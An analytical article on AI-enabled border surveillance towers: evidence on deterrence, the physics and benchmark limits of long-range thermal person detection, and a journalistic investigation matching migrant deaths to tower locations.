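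One result fits the deterrence explanation less well. Many Central American migrants at the time were seeking asylum and gave themselves up to the first agent they met, so towers should have had little effect on them. Mexican migrants had more reason to hide. Yet in the model with separate trends for each sector, arrests of Central Americans fell by 56%, while arrests of Mexicans fell by only 8.5%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The paper suggests that smugglers chose the routes, or that harsher treatment of asylum seekers after 2016 made more of them avoid agents. Either could be true, but some of the decline may also have come from changes in migration through Tucson that the model did not account for.

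Detours create another problem for the estimate. If ten people detour into the next zone and agents arrest them there instead of near the tower, total arrests don't change. But the covered zone has ten fewer arrests and its neighbour ten more, and the method may count both changes as the tower's effect. The same thing happens if the Border Patrol sends extra agents to the surrounding zones, as a CBP expert told the researchers it might. The distortion should be greatest in the comparison confined to Tucson, where zones without towers are often next to zones that have them. That comparison gave the smallest estimate, so the distortion probably doesn't explain the whole result.

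### Routes around the towers

The RAND researchers thought that people avoiding a tower's zone were more likely to change their route than to give up the journey. This helps the Border Patrol if the new route leads towards waiting agents, but a detour into unwatched mountains only moves the crossing and makes the walk harder.

A 2019 University of Arizona study linked tower locations to migrants' routes and to the places where remains were later found. That link alone doesn't show that the towers changed the routes, because the Border Patrol chooses sites partly by where people already walk, and fences, patrols and smugglers also affect routes. A 2025 study in *Political Geography*, as described by Defense One, found that going around surveillance zones doubled people's water loss. Together with the official's remark about the viewshed, these findings make it fairly likely that some people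 go around the towers, though how many is unknown.

Detours around the towers weaken the sceptics' claim that towers have no effect, because people wouldn't walk extra miles through a desert to avoid something they thought was harmless. But the detours also support the complaint that a tower has no effect beyond its cameras' range.

### The dispute over what counts as success

Wayne Esser and Ilia Rosenberg, two consultants, criticized the RAND study in HSToday. They argue that arrests are too weak a measure to support any conclusion about a particular technology. They say a new system first leads to more arrests, then arrests fall because smugglers adjust and move elsewhere. They add that the study compares equipment used in very different places. Fixed towers with long-range radar suit the open desert, whereas remote-video towers stand near fences and lights, where radar would be of little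 use.

Their point about terrain is sound, and it undermines any ranking of tower types. It is a weaker objection to the comparison made entirely within the Tucson sector. The initial rise in arrests is also hard to find in the last batch of fixed towers, where arrests were already far below the comparison within six months. Both men sell advice to companies in this market, and Rosenberg used to work for the security division of Boeing, SBInet's main contractor. That doesn't make them wrong, but they also call the current system "very effective" without offering any measure of their own.

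Arrests are a poor measure of whether a tower works, both for CBP and for its critics. CBP can take a rise in arrests as proof that the tower detects people, while a critic can take it as proof that nobody was deterred. CBP can attribute a fall to deterrence, while a critic can attribute it to agents catching fewer people. National totals don't help either, because arrests fell from 1.6 million in 2000 to 304,000 in 2017 while the government was adding agents, fences and cameras, then more than tripled by 2019 as it added more.

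A rate would be better than a total, but the usual rate can make the Border Patrol look worse when a tower detects more people. DHS divides arrests by arrests plus known escapes. Suppose that 100 people cross, and agents arrest 40 and find the tracks of ten others. The rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If a good new tower lets agents arrest 50 and see another 40 escape on camera, the rate falls to 50 out of 90, or 56%, even though they caught more people.

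The evidence lacks an independent count of how many people crossed, including those the tower didn't detect. The RAND researchers recommended studying crossings on the unwatched routes around each tower and how agents move when a tower is installed. CBP could also choose at random which of several suitable sites gets a tower first, which would remove the suspicion that towers go where arrests were about to fall anyway.

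### How far the old faults apply to the new towers

The towers' makers could reply that this evidence concerns older equipment, which is a good answer to part of the record. ISIS, SBInet and the remote-video towers in the RAND study all needed agents to watch screens. None of the studies tested a detector like the one GDIT describes, which is trained to tell a cow from a person in a particular landscape. A low share of arrests from a system that relied on tired people is weak evidence about one that uses software to examine every camera view.

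Better detectors should also reduce the time staff spend on needless alerts. When rain sets off the radar, the software can check the camera image and find no person in it, provided the rain doesn't obscure the view. The software helps less with the "legitimate activity" that wasted staff time under ISIS, because that activity would still set off nuisance alerts.

Delays in moving data between radars, cameras and command centres spoiled Project 28. A tower that does the recognition on board avoids some of these delays, and CBP now buys existing products instead of having one designed. But integrating towers from several companies is still a problem, and CBP's common display for all its sensors is effectively on pause.

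Software can't fix a broken camera or extend its view past a ridge. Enough AI-enabled towers in the right places might make the alternative routes unusable, as Defense One suggests, but CBP intends most of the planned towers for coasts and other waters, not the desert. The deterrent effect may not depend on the detector at all, because migrants and smugglers react to a tower that they can see or have heard about. The fixed towers were 80 to 160 feet (24 to 49 m) tall, while the standard autonomous tower is only 33 feet high. The shorter tower may deter fewer people and so lead to more arrests. A simple count of arrests would then make it look better than the fixed towers for a reason that has little to do with its software.

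A new detector does not resolve GAO's complaint about testing either. CBP has been more careful with the extended-range towers than with the fixed ones, since a pilot passed an acceptance test before the large order, but testing for the programme's future deployments had not begun when GAO reported in 2026. The newer equipment does offer better record-keeping, because CBP could count dismissed alerts from the events the towers store, which it could not have done from its assist records.

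## What a camera detector can see at several kilometres

At several kilometres, a person fills very few pixels in the camera image, so a detector has little to work with. Hot ground, moving air or a single bush can spoil even those pixels.

### Pixels on target

At night the towers depend on thermal cameras, which pick up the heat radiation that people give off whether or not there is any light. Engineers call the number of pixels that a person fills the "pixels on target". For a person of height $h$ at distance $d$, a lens of focal length $f$ and sensor pixels of width $p$, the height in pixels is

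$$n = \frac{h f}{p\,d}$$

In a hypothetical thermal camera with 15-micrometre pixels and a 500 mm lens, each pixel covers 0.24 m at 8 km (5 miles). A person 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide would be about 7 pixels tall and 2 wide, or about 15 pixels in all. At 2.4 km, the stated range of CBP's standard autonomous tower for people, the same person would be about 24 pixels tall and 7 wide, or about 160 in all. A backpack 30 cm deep would add about one pixel to the person's width in a side view at 8 km, so labels such as "person with a large backpack" are plausible only at much shorter distances.

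*Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Jobert, Delubac and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule that a pedestrian must be about 20 pixels tall for software to detect them with high confidence. By that rule, the example camera would detect people out to about 2.8 km. The rule is cautious, because in road trials two cameras from Lynred, the thermal-sensor maker that employs the lead author, detected people at 90 and 140 metres, where they were roughly 10 and 15 pixels tall. If 10 pixels were enough, the example camera would reach 5.7 km.

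Getting 20 pixels on a person at 8 km would take a lens with a focal length of 1.4 metres, and longer lenses cover a narrower strip of ground. At that distance, even the 500 mm lens on a sensor 640 pixels wide covers a strip only about 150 metres across. A supplier that claims to detect people automatically at 8 km therefore needs a very long lens, finer pixels or a detector that works with fewer pixels than the rule suggests.

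### The Johnson criteria

Discussions of camera range often rely on the Johnson criteria, which John Johnson published in 1958. He measured how much detail people needed in an image to pick out military targets. His unit was the cycle, a pair of one light and one dark line, which takes at least two pixels to show. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives the number of cycles across the target at which a group of observers succeeded half the time: 1.0 for detection (something of interest is there), 4.0 for recognition (it is a tank and not a jeep) and 6.4 for identification (it is a particular type of tank).

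The Border Patrol uses "identification" to mean telling a human from an animal or a vehicle, which is closer to what Johnson called recognition. A camera's "detection range" in Johnson's sense may be much longer than the distance at which anyone can tell a person from a calf.

Later researchers turned the criteria into a formula. If $r$ is the number of cycles across the target divided by the number needed for 50% success, the chance of success is

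$$P = \frac{r^{E}}{1+r^{E}}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,r$$

Newer versions measure the target by the square root of its area, which is 0.92 m for the person above. The example camera then gives these results for a human viewer:

| Distance | Person's height in pixels | Cycles across the person | Chance of noticing something | Chance of telling what kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 km | 24 | 6.4 | nearly 100% | 86% |
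| 8 km | 7 | 1.9 | 93% | 10% |
| 12 km | 5 | 1.3 | 71% | 3% |

The figures overstate what the camera can see because they assume a sharp image, good contrast, a plain background and unlimited viewing time. Sjaardema and colleagues recount that researchers in 1983 found observers needed 0.5 cycles to detect a target in an uncluttered scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. If observers need 2.5 cycles, the chance of noticing a person at 8 km falls from 93% to 30%.

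The criteria describe people looking at pictures, and there are good reasons not to apply them to software. They average over observers who differ in training and motivation. Software has no such differences, but its success depends on the images used to train it, which the formula leaves out. Software can also be better than people at detecting one pattern and worse at another. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (Reith and Wandell, 2019) reports that a neural network matched the best mathematically possible performance on only some patterns. The criteria also give a chance of success without a false-alarm rate, which matters more for a program that examines thousands of pictures an hour than for a person looking at one.

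### The gap between 5 and 7.5 miles

Anduril's extended-range tower works only "in operator mode" between about 5 and 7.5 miles (8 and 12 km), according to Shephard Media's *New Anduril extended range sensor deployed at US–Mexican border*. The camera presumably still produces a usable picture at 12 km, since an operator would need one too. This suggests that a person can interpret images on which Anduril no longer trusts its software.

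Movement probably explains part of this. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a traditional rule that observers need only two-thirds as much detail to detect a moving target as a still one. By that rule, someone watching live video could notice a walker at 12 km about as easily as a motionless person at 8 km. An operator can also use context, such as five specks in single file on a known smuggling trail. Software can learn to use movement and context too, so better programs could extend the 5-mile limit.

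The table suggests that an operator searching the outer 2.5 miles will often see something moving without being able to tell what it is. Sending agents to check every such object would be expensive, so it may make sense to wait until the object comes closer.

Anduril also doesn't specify what the tower can detect at that range, referring only to "objects of interest". A pickup truck seen side-on at 8 km would cover about 170 pixels in the example camera's image, slightly more than a person at 2.4 km. The advertised range would therefore be true even if the tower could automatically detect trucks at 5 miles but people only at a much shorter distance.

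### What goes wrong outdoors

A thermal camera can show a person only if they contrast with the ground behind them. *Heterogeneous Graph Transformer for Multiple Tiny Object Tracking in RGB-T Videos* (2024) uses the term "thermal crossover" for when a target is about as warm as its background or other objects. In a desert this can happen twice a day, as the ground heats past a person's surface temperature in the morning and cools past it in the evening. During the day, between these crossovers, the person may appear as a cool patch on hot ground. Clothing makes the contrast harder to predict. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) points out that the body's core stays near 37°C, but clothes can reduce the difference at the surface, which is what the camera detects.

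Warm ground causes false alarms as well as misses. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) describes drone flights on which software missed people standing on or near hot rocks, and flagged hot rocks, patches of ground and tree branches as people. A human viewer could recognise the false detections by eye, which supports having someone check the picture. That software was much simpler than today's.

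Hot ground also stirs the air above it. This turbulence makes distant images ripple, blur and flicker (Liu, Hill and Anantrasirichai, *JDATT*, 2025). At 8 km, a ripple that shifts part of the example camera's picture by one pixel moves the edge of a person by half the width of the body. Programs can partly correct the image before looking for targets, but in the tests reported in *DMAT* (2025), detection was still significantly less accurate for small objects, and people always appear small at these distances.

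Fog, dust and rain affect thermal cameras less than ordinary ones over short distances. Jobert and colleagues explain that the longer wavelengths thermal cameras detect pass through smoke and dust with little scattering, though fog still absorbs some of the radiation. They also put water drops in front of both kinds of camera. Once a drop was wider than about 3 mm, the detector's confidence score for the ordinary image fell below the level needed to report a pedestrian, while its score for the thermal image didn't change.

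These results are encouraging, but a border camera looks through much more air. In range models such as the one in *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019), the apparent temperature difference falls exponentially with distance. If a mist lets 90% of the radiation through each kilometre, a person who is 5°C warmer than the ground appears 3.9°C warmer at 2.4 km and 2.2°C warmer at 8 km. Modern sensors can register differences of 0.05°C, so they can still detect the person. But the person may be hard to distinguish from rocks and bushes, which may also differ from each other by 2°C.

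Terrain and vegetation can hide a person completely. A camera on an 80-foot (24 m) tower looks almost horizontally at distant ground, so on a flat plain, a 2-metre bush 8 km away hides a standing adult for more than 100 metres behind it, and someone crouching for much longer. Low banks have the same effect, as do dry washes, which smugglers would choose anyway. If the person is only partly hidden, the detector has only the visible part to work with, which for a walker in waist-high brush at 8 km is three or four pixels tall. *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (2025) lists partly hidden people among the cases that its combined colour and thermal detector tended to miss.

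People who walk close together may merge into one shape. In the example, a 25 cm gap between two people at 8 km is one pixel wide, and slight blur will close it. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes separating distant heat sources that are close together as a research problem in its own right. Merging may help detection, since a larger warm patch is easier to notice. But a wide blob doesn't look much like a person, so the system may not alert the operator. If it does, two agents may respond expecting one person and find six.

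Agents have reported that towers misidentified people as cattle. At 8 km, a cow seen from behind might be 6 pixels tall and 3 wide, against 7 by 2 for a person. At close range, software separates animals from their surroundings well. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on over 12,000 thermal images of deer, which found 96% of the deer in the evaluation. The detector's main limitation, according to the paper, was its short range, due to the camera's low resolution.

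A detector may also fail because a place looks unfamiliar. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) found that performance depended far more on the range of backgrounds in the training images than on variation in the animals' appearance. Newer software has the same weakness. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested thermal-image detectors for small drones on unfamiliar datasets. In one case, the share of detections that were false rose from 3% on familiar data to 76% on unfamiliar data. Detectors also lost a target abruptly when the camera adjusted its own contrast, as thermal cameras do when something hot enters the picture. A truck with a hot engine could trigger the same adjustment in a tower's camera.

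### What published tests found

No public test of a border tower reports both how many people the tower detected at each distance and how many false alarms it gave. The nearest substitutes are academic tests on shared image collections. None fully matches a tower, but the detectors they test fail in similar ways.

| Test | What the detector had to find | Targets found | False detections | Likeness to a border tower |
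|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and colleagues, familiar distances | Vehicles in the desert at 1–2.5 km, thermal | over 99% | under 1% of detections | Close in terrain, camera and distance, but no people |
| Safdar and colleagues, new distance | The same vehicles at 3 km | 44% | 49% of detections | As above |
| Venkat and Anjali, thermal | People seen from a drone | 54.5% | 0.14 per image | Small figures, but seen from above |
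| Venkat and Anjali, colour | People in mountain country, at new locations | 45% | 0.87 per image | Small figures and unfamiliar ground, but no thermal camera |
| Li and colleagues | People seen from a drone, colour and thermal | not given | not given | Similar in pixel size, but seen from above |

The test by Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, comes closest to the conditions around a tower. They used US Army recordings of vehicles driving in circles in a desert, by day and night. Their detector was almost perfect at the distances on which they had trained it. At 3 km it found fewer than half of the vehicles, and about half of its detections were wrong. (It also had to name the type of vehicle, which a border tower need not do, so some of these errors would be harmless.)

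Most of that fall probably happened because the detector had learned what these vehicles looked like at four particular distances. A vehicle looks only 17% smaller at 3 km than at 2.5 km, which is too small a change to explain most of the drop. The near-perfect result may also be inflated, because the training and test images probably came from the same one-minute videos, in which neighbouring frames are almost identical. The recordings include people on foot, but Safdar and colleagues didn't use that footage.

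Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured how much such overlap can matter. They tested their own small detector on thermal images. It found 32.7% of the people when the training and test images shared recordings, but only 12.3%, with slightly more false alarms, when the researchers kept whole recordings apart. They caution that the comparison was exploratory. A standard detector did much better on the separated recordings, with the 54.5% shown in the table. Anyone reading a supplier's accuracy figure should therefore ask whether the test images came from places that also appeared in the training images.

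They also filmed a person from a drone in ordinary colour. When the person walked along a trail in red, a standard detector's 16 best guesses included them in up to 92% of images taken from 117 metres up. When someone stayed still in earth-coloured clothes, the best figure from 60 metres or higher was 7.5%. The samples were small, and the still person was sometimes under trees. The result still matters at a border, where people avoiding detection may wear dull colours and lie down when they think a camera is watching. A thermal camera might do better, since it doesn't depend on colour.

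*MQCODet* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports results by size, measured as the square root of area. By that measure, the person in the worked example is about 4 pixels at 8 km and 13 at 2.4 km. The detector scored 26% for people under 8 pixels, 46% for those from 8 to 12, and 59% for those from 12 to 20. The score fell to 32% for those from 20 to 32 pixels, perhaps because the dataset has few people that large.

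These scores are average precision, which summarises sensitivity and precision across all thresholds but doesn't give either at a particular threshold. The scoring is also stricter than a border agency needs. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For a person 2 pixels wide, a box one pixel too far to the left overlaps by only a third and counts as a failure, though it would send an agent to the right place. With a more lenient overlap rule, the overall score rose from 54.7% to 64.1%.

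A tower's one advantage over all these tests is that it can look repeatedly. A detector that finds a person in half of its images would miss them in all of five independent images only about 3% of the time. But the images are rarely independent, because a person behind a bush in one is usually still behind it in the next.

Good results on test images may not carry over to real searches. Venkat and Anjali recount that Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 images from the search for a missing hiker. The detector had found 84% of people in a standard set of search images, but in this search it gave no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

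### Setting the alert threshold

A detector's confidence score for a person falls with distance because the person appears smaller, so the advertised range depends partly on the alert threshold. Jobert and colleagues measured ranges of 90 and 140 metres with a threshold of 80%. A lower threshold would have given longer ranges with the same cameras, but also more false detections. An advertised range therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

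In the mountain-country results, the standard detector found 45.1% of people with a stricter threshold and made 0.87 false detections per image. With a looser threshold, it found 53.1% and made 1.68. The looser threshold therefore found eight more people in every hundred but almost doubled the false detections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is. An agency searching for a lost child in August should accept the extra false detections, but one with a single operator for 20 towers may not be able to handle them.

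Even a well-chosen threshold may not suit another site. Venkat and Anjali set theirs at one location to allow a fixed number of false detections. When they used it at other locations, the standard detector made 1.7 to 3.4 times that number. If towers behave similarly, CBP can't copy one threshold from a test site to hundreds of towers. Staff would have to adjust the threshold for each tower's terrain, and probably again when the season changes.

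One way to improve the trade-off between missed people and false alarms is to have a larger program check the doubtful cases. When Venkat and Anjali did this with the 16 best candidates from each image, the share of people found rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. False detections also fell overall, but that could have been chance. Requiring a target to persist over several images cut false alarms in their thermal tests from 0.20 to 0.11 per image, without a clear change in the share of people found. On a tower, this rule would mainly risk missing people who are visible only for a moment.

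### Adding radar

The example camera, with its 640-pixel sensor, would need about 330 positions to cover a full circle. At two seconds per position, that takes 11 minutes, long enough for someone to walk 900 metres. Radar scans the whole area much faster, and its detections are used to aim the camera.

Radar also measures distance, which a single camera can't do well. A warm shape 7 pixels tall could be an adult at 8 km or a coyote at 2 km, and knowing the distance rules one of them out. The camera can show what kind of object the radar has found. The combination is well established in perimeter security. *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024) describes alarm systems that use it, including one that researchers tested on a barbed-wire fence. The task is much easier at a fence than in open country, because the distances are short and nobody has a good reason to cross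 the fence.

How much it helps to combine radar with a camera depends on whether an alert requires both to detect someone. Suppose the radar detects 90% of walkers and the camera 80%, and that their failures are unrelated. If an alert requires both, the tower detects 72% of walkers. If either is enough, it detects 98%, but the operator also gets the false alarms of both. A tower that turns its camera only where the radar has found movement follows the stricter rule, so it will have fewer false alarms but miss more walkers than one that accepts either detection.

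A system also has to detect when one of its sensors is working poorly. The surveillance system in *TriNetra* (2026) combines colour and thermal images and gives the thermal image less weight when its quality is poor. When the researchers deliberately degraded the thermal images, the system scored 43.6% with this adjustment, 29.2% with the thermal images at full weight, and 25.0% without them. Even at full weight, the degraded images improved the score.

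Radar and cameras often fail for related reasons, so the 98% is too optimistic. A ridge blocks both, and heavy rain can clutter the radar and dim the camera's picture. Fusion helps most where the two have different weaknesses, such as on open ground when the desert is as warm as a person. The camera sees almost nothing then, but the radar can still detect a person walking.

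## People the towers missed and towers that were not working

A miss can be discovered only if other evidence, sometimes a body, shows that a person was there. In September 2026 *MIT Technology Review* and the *Times of San Diego* published "Dying on Camera", a series about people who died near border towers. It is probably the largest public search for misses so far, but it is hard to interpret because operators may have seen some of the people who died.

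### Matching remains to towers

The journalists began with places where human remains had been found. More than 1,700 cases came from Humane Borders, an aid group that puts out water in the Arizona desert and maps deaths with the Pima County medical examiner. Nearly 1,000 came from No More Deaths, another Arizona aid group, and covered California, New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Texas. These records left out most of Texas, so the journalists asked sheriffs in 17 Texas counties for their files. Fourteen supplied usable records, totalling over 4,000 pages, which added more than 1,500 cases. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a column that summarises other outlets' reporting.

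The journalists left out deaths without a precise location, which gave them nearly 4,000 cases, the earliest from 2015. This is well short of the total number of deaths in the period. The government's figures, which CBP admits are incomplete, include 895 deaths in fiscal 2022 and 704 in fiscal 2023, according to *EE. UU. gasta miles de millones en vigilancia fronteriza* from the Mexican news outlet Uno TV.

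The journalists started with the tower locations on the map that EFF published in April 2026, which shows about 600 of the roughly 800 towers the government appears to have. They checked each location on satellite images, then spent months comparing images from different dates to estimate when each tower was built. They did this to avoid counting deaths near towers that didn't exist yet.

They also had to estimate when each person died. Greg Hess, who runs the Pima County medical examiner's office, advised them on how to date a death roughly from descriptions of the body and its surroundings. The uncertainty can be large. His office handled eight migrant deaths in one April, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Deaths persist in Arizona desert, despite fewer migrant crossings*. Two of the people had been dead for less than a day and one for less than a week, but the other five were already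 skeletons. Bodies don't take long to reach that state in the dry desert air. If a tower goes up in March and someone finds a skeleton beside it in September, it may be impossible to tell which was there first.

Finally, the journalists used the shape of the terrain to estimate whether each tower had a clear view of where the remains lay.

### More than 1,050 deaths within range

Journalists counted more than 1,050 people who died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one such death. More than 110 of them died near Anduril's autonomous towers, all since 2021, according to Newsroom America. The Anduril count is more useful for judging the detectors, because many of the other towers relied on a person watching a screen.

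The total is an undercount because it leaves out deaths near the roughly 200 towers missing from the map, and because many remains are never found. In June 2026, volunteers from Battalion Search and Rescue spent six days searching the desert in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where they had already reported more than 40 sites. A reporter who joined them for two days found a human jawbone beside some clothing under a bush, as she recounts in KSUT's *A view from outside detention centers in the Borderlands* (2026).

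The 1,050 deaths near towers are about 26% of the cases, so roughly three-quarters of the people died out of range of any tower on the map. The Conversation reports that towers have pushed migrants onto more remote and more lethal routes beyond the zones of detection, which is consistent with the 26%. But the figure would also be consistent with a network that covers about a quarter of the routes and has no effect on where people die. Telling the two apart would require knowing how much of migrants' walking takes place within range.

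Roads may distort the share as well. In KNAU's *Fewer migrants are crossing the Mexico-Arizona border* (2026), Miranda Haley, who speaks for a group that maintains water tanks in southern Arizona, points out that recorded deaths cluster along roads because people can reach the bodies there. Crews also need access to build and service towers, so the remains that people find may be closer to towers, on average, than those nobody finds.

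A tower's true range for detecting a person on foot may be shorter than its advertised range. Area grows with the square of distance, so if the true range were 80% of the advertised one, the towers would cover only 64% of the advertised area. If the deaths were spread evenly over the advertised area, about 670 of the 1,050 would still be within range. That is still a lot of people, but the headline figure depends heavily on the sellers' own claims.

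Most of the deaths were outside the towers' blind spots, even though some towers can see only about 10% of the area they supposedly cover, according to the regional news site VirasoroVirtual's *Torres de vigilancia con IA en la frontera de EE.UU* (2026). This is the investigation's most important finding about the towers because it means that hills blocking the view don't explain most of the cases. However, a terrain model can show that a ridge is in the way but may well miss a narrow wash, and it normally leaves out bushes where an exhausted person might crawl for shade.

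The place where someone died is also only where their walk ended. A person whose body lay behind a hill may have crossed a mile of open ground in front of the camera an hour earlier. Checking only whether a tower had a clear view of the place of death can therefore overlook real misses. It can also suggest a miss where a bush hid the person from the camera.

### California

More than 120 towers stand along the border in California. The *Times of San Diego* counted at least 138 cases in four years in which someone found migrants' remains within range of one. *MIT Technology Review* estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of those places, according to Newsroom America. Terrain may have blocked the view of the others, possibly close to half. The reporting focused on the steep Otay Mountain Wilderness outside San Diego.

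One of the people who died there was Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman who crossed the border on 14 September 2025. She had been walking for only a couple of hours when she got lost, according to *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026). She sent voice messages to her mother and sister along the way. In the last one, that afternoon, she told them she couldn't go on. No one collected her remains for about two weeks.

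A General Dynamics tower stood one mile (1.6 km) from where the woman died, and a newer Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles (2.3 km) away on the other side of a hill. CBP's standard autonomous tower has a 1.5-mile range for detecting people, so a map that drew a circle of that radius around the Anduril tower would show her as covered, but the hill probably blocked its view. It is less clear why the General Dynamics tower apparently missed her.

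### José Morales Bernal

In their main article, O'Donnell and Guo describe the death of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. He walked within range of three newly installed Anduril towers. Employees of a nearby landfill saw him that morning. Some hours later they found him lying motionless in the sand and called the Border Patrol. He was dead when agents arrived 45 minutes later. He died of environmental exposure, according to the autopsy.

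He lay 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest tower, according to Newsroom America, or 360 metres, according to VirasoroVirtual. The figure in feet is more likely to be right, since the original source is an American magazine and a translator could easily have changed the unit without changing the number. The discrepancy makes little difference to detection. Even at 360 metres, a standing man would be about 160 pixels tall in the image from the example camera in the previous section, many times what a detector needs, so if the towers missed him, distance can't be the reason.

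His case also shows that a detection can come too late to help. Agents took 45 minutes to reach him after a phone call from people beside him. A tower alert at the time of that call would probably not have saved him, but one that morning, while he was still walking, might have.

Another 18 people died in the same stretch of desert that year, within range of the three towers. VirasoroVirtual recounts two more deaths near autonomous towers. In one, a man and his 30-year-old brother had walked more than a kilometre within range of two towers when the brother began struggling to breathe. The man dragged him into the shade. Agents came only after the man had waved at a helicopter, and by then his brother was dead. In the other, a 24-year-old woman died near an Anduril tower that should have had a clear view of the spot. Her body lay there for weeks until agents on patrol found it.

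Those weeks probably shouldn't be counted as hundreds of separate failures by the tower, because the radar detects movement and a dead body doesn't move. A body also cools or warms until it is close to the temperature of the ground, so it barely stands out on a thermal camera. The tower's failure was not detecting her while she was still walking towards the place where she died.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that the towers save lives. Marketplace's *Flaws in AI-powered surveillance tech are costing lives at the southern border* (2026) notes that officials have promoted aid to people in distress as one of the network's benefits. But someone who has collapsed under a bush in the afternoon heat is about the hardest target for a tower to detect, and a tower will do best at finding people who are still well enough to walk.

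### What agents remembered

The journalists interviewed more than 45 people, among them current and former Border Patrol agents. Uno TV gives the fullest account of what the agents said about the towers. The agents said that algorithms had labelled groups of people as cattle, and that rafts covered with tarpaulins had raised no alert. A tarpaulin costs a few dollars and hides the shape of the people under it and much of their heat. The missed rafts matter because the programme is about to put most of its new towers beside water.

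Several agents also estimated that in the early years the towers failed to record 10% to 15% of the events they should have detected. If those estimates are accurate, the towers had a sensitivity of 85% to 90%, which is respectable for a new system in open desert.

The estimate shouldn't be taken at face value, because it is a recollection and nobody has published a count behind it. Agents can know about a miss only if footprints, a ground sensor or a colleague revealed the people afterwards, so the estimate leaves out groups that got through without a trace. That would make the true share of misses higher. But people remember the nights the system failed better than the nights it worked, which would make the true share lower. The software has also changed since then. The estimate is most useful as evidence that agents who worked with the towers did not think the towers caught everyone.

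Agents said that when a large group split up or walked from one tower's area into the next, the system lost track of people it had already detected. A count of first detections would still include such a group as a success, even though agents might be searching for it in the wrong place.

Other accounts concern what agents did after an alert. Agents said they were too stretched to respond to everything, and that on older towers one person might be watching dozens of cameras while also handling radios and ground sensors. They also admitted that they sometimes waited on purpose, for instance to see which route a group would take. Waiting may be sensible police work when the group is carrying drugs, but if the group has too little water, the delay could kill someone the tower had detected.

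In a few cases the authorities certainly knew that people were in danger, so better detectors would have made no difference. The journalists documented a camera operator who saw migrants fall into a river, and volunteers who gave the authorities the coordinates of lost people whom searchers later found dead.

### What the deaths can't distinguish

Fitzgerald (2026) recommends Perlmutter's article in *She Died at the San Diego Border*, written for the website Longreads, and quotes Perlmutter's conclusion that either the system didn't detect these people or it did and officials didn't respond. Each possibility covers several different failures that need different remedies.

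| Possible cause | Evidence that it happens | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain or brush hid the person, or CBP had set the tower to skip the area | Some towers see about 10% of their stated area, and Anduril cites limits that CBP sets for privacy | Terrain survey and the tower's settings |
| The tower was broken | Agents say that some cameras on older towers are usually out of order | Maintenance log |
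| The detector missed the person | Agents recall people labelled as cattle and rafts that raised no alert | Stored video |
| An operator overlooked the alert, dismissed it or chose to wait | Agents say they sometimes hold back to watch a group's route | Alert log |
| No agent was free or near enough | Agents say they are stretched too thin | Dispatch and radio logs |

Almost all the records in the last column belong to CBP. The journalists concluded that outsiders would find it nearly impossible to tell whether the government saw a particular person. The Border Patrol doesn't disclose which alerts came in around the time of a death.

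The number of deaths isn't enough to calculate a tower's sensitivity either. Suppose that agents reach everyone a tower detects, that all of those people survive, and that 1% of the people it misses die. Ten deaths would then mean that the tower missed 1,000 people. That could be 10% of 10,000 people who walked past, or half of 2,000. The first tower would be fairly good and the second very poor, but the map would show ten deaths for both.

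If all 19 people who died near the three towers in New Mexico passed all three, a rough calculation suggests that independent misses are an unlikely explanation. Suppose each tower misses 15% of walkers, the top of the agents' range, and the three fail independently. All three would then miss the same person about 0.3% of the time ($0.15^3 \approx 0.0034$). If 1% of the people all three missed died, it would take about 560,000 walkers to produce 19 deaths. The Border Patrol's whole Tucson sector, one of the busiest on the border, made about 463,000 arrests in 2024. Something that affected the towers together is more plausible, such as low ground that hid people from all of them, or a station that couldn't respond to their alerts.

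Arizona offers a crude test of whether people died mainly because agents were too busy. Arrests in the Tucson sector fell 96%, from more than 463,000 in 2024 to just over 18,000 in 2026, while recorded deaths fell only 25%, from 157 to 117, according to KJZZ's *U.S.-Mexico border deaths continued even as Border Patrol arrests plummeted* (2026). If overload had been the main cause, deaths should have fallen much further.

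That comparison has several limitations. Many of the people arrested in 2024 were asylum seekers who looked for an agent to surrender to, so the number of people trying to hide fell by less than 96%. KNAU notes that most remains are found several months to a year after death, so some of the deaths counted in 2026 happened when more people were crossing. Joel Smith of Humane Borders told KNAU that those who still cross now go through the Baboquivari mountains, which are steeper and have less surveillance than the valley they used before. The figures also cover the entire sector, a large part of which is outside the towers' view. They therefore weaken the staffing explanation only a little.

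### The replies

Anduril told the journalists that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that a death nearby doesn't mean a tower missed a detection. It added that the real range depends on terrain, obstacles and CBP's privacy limits. All of this is true, and the second point also appears in the table. Anduril also suggested that some of the investigation's data were wrong, but didn't specify which. General Dynamics referred questions to CBP, and Elbit did not reply.

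Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, wrote in reply that the autonomous towers use artificial intelligence to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. She said CBP evaluates the technology by its effect on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission results. She did not address the deaths or the individual cases.

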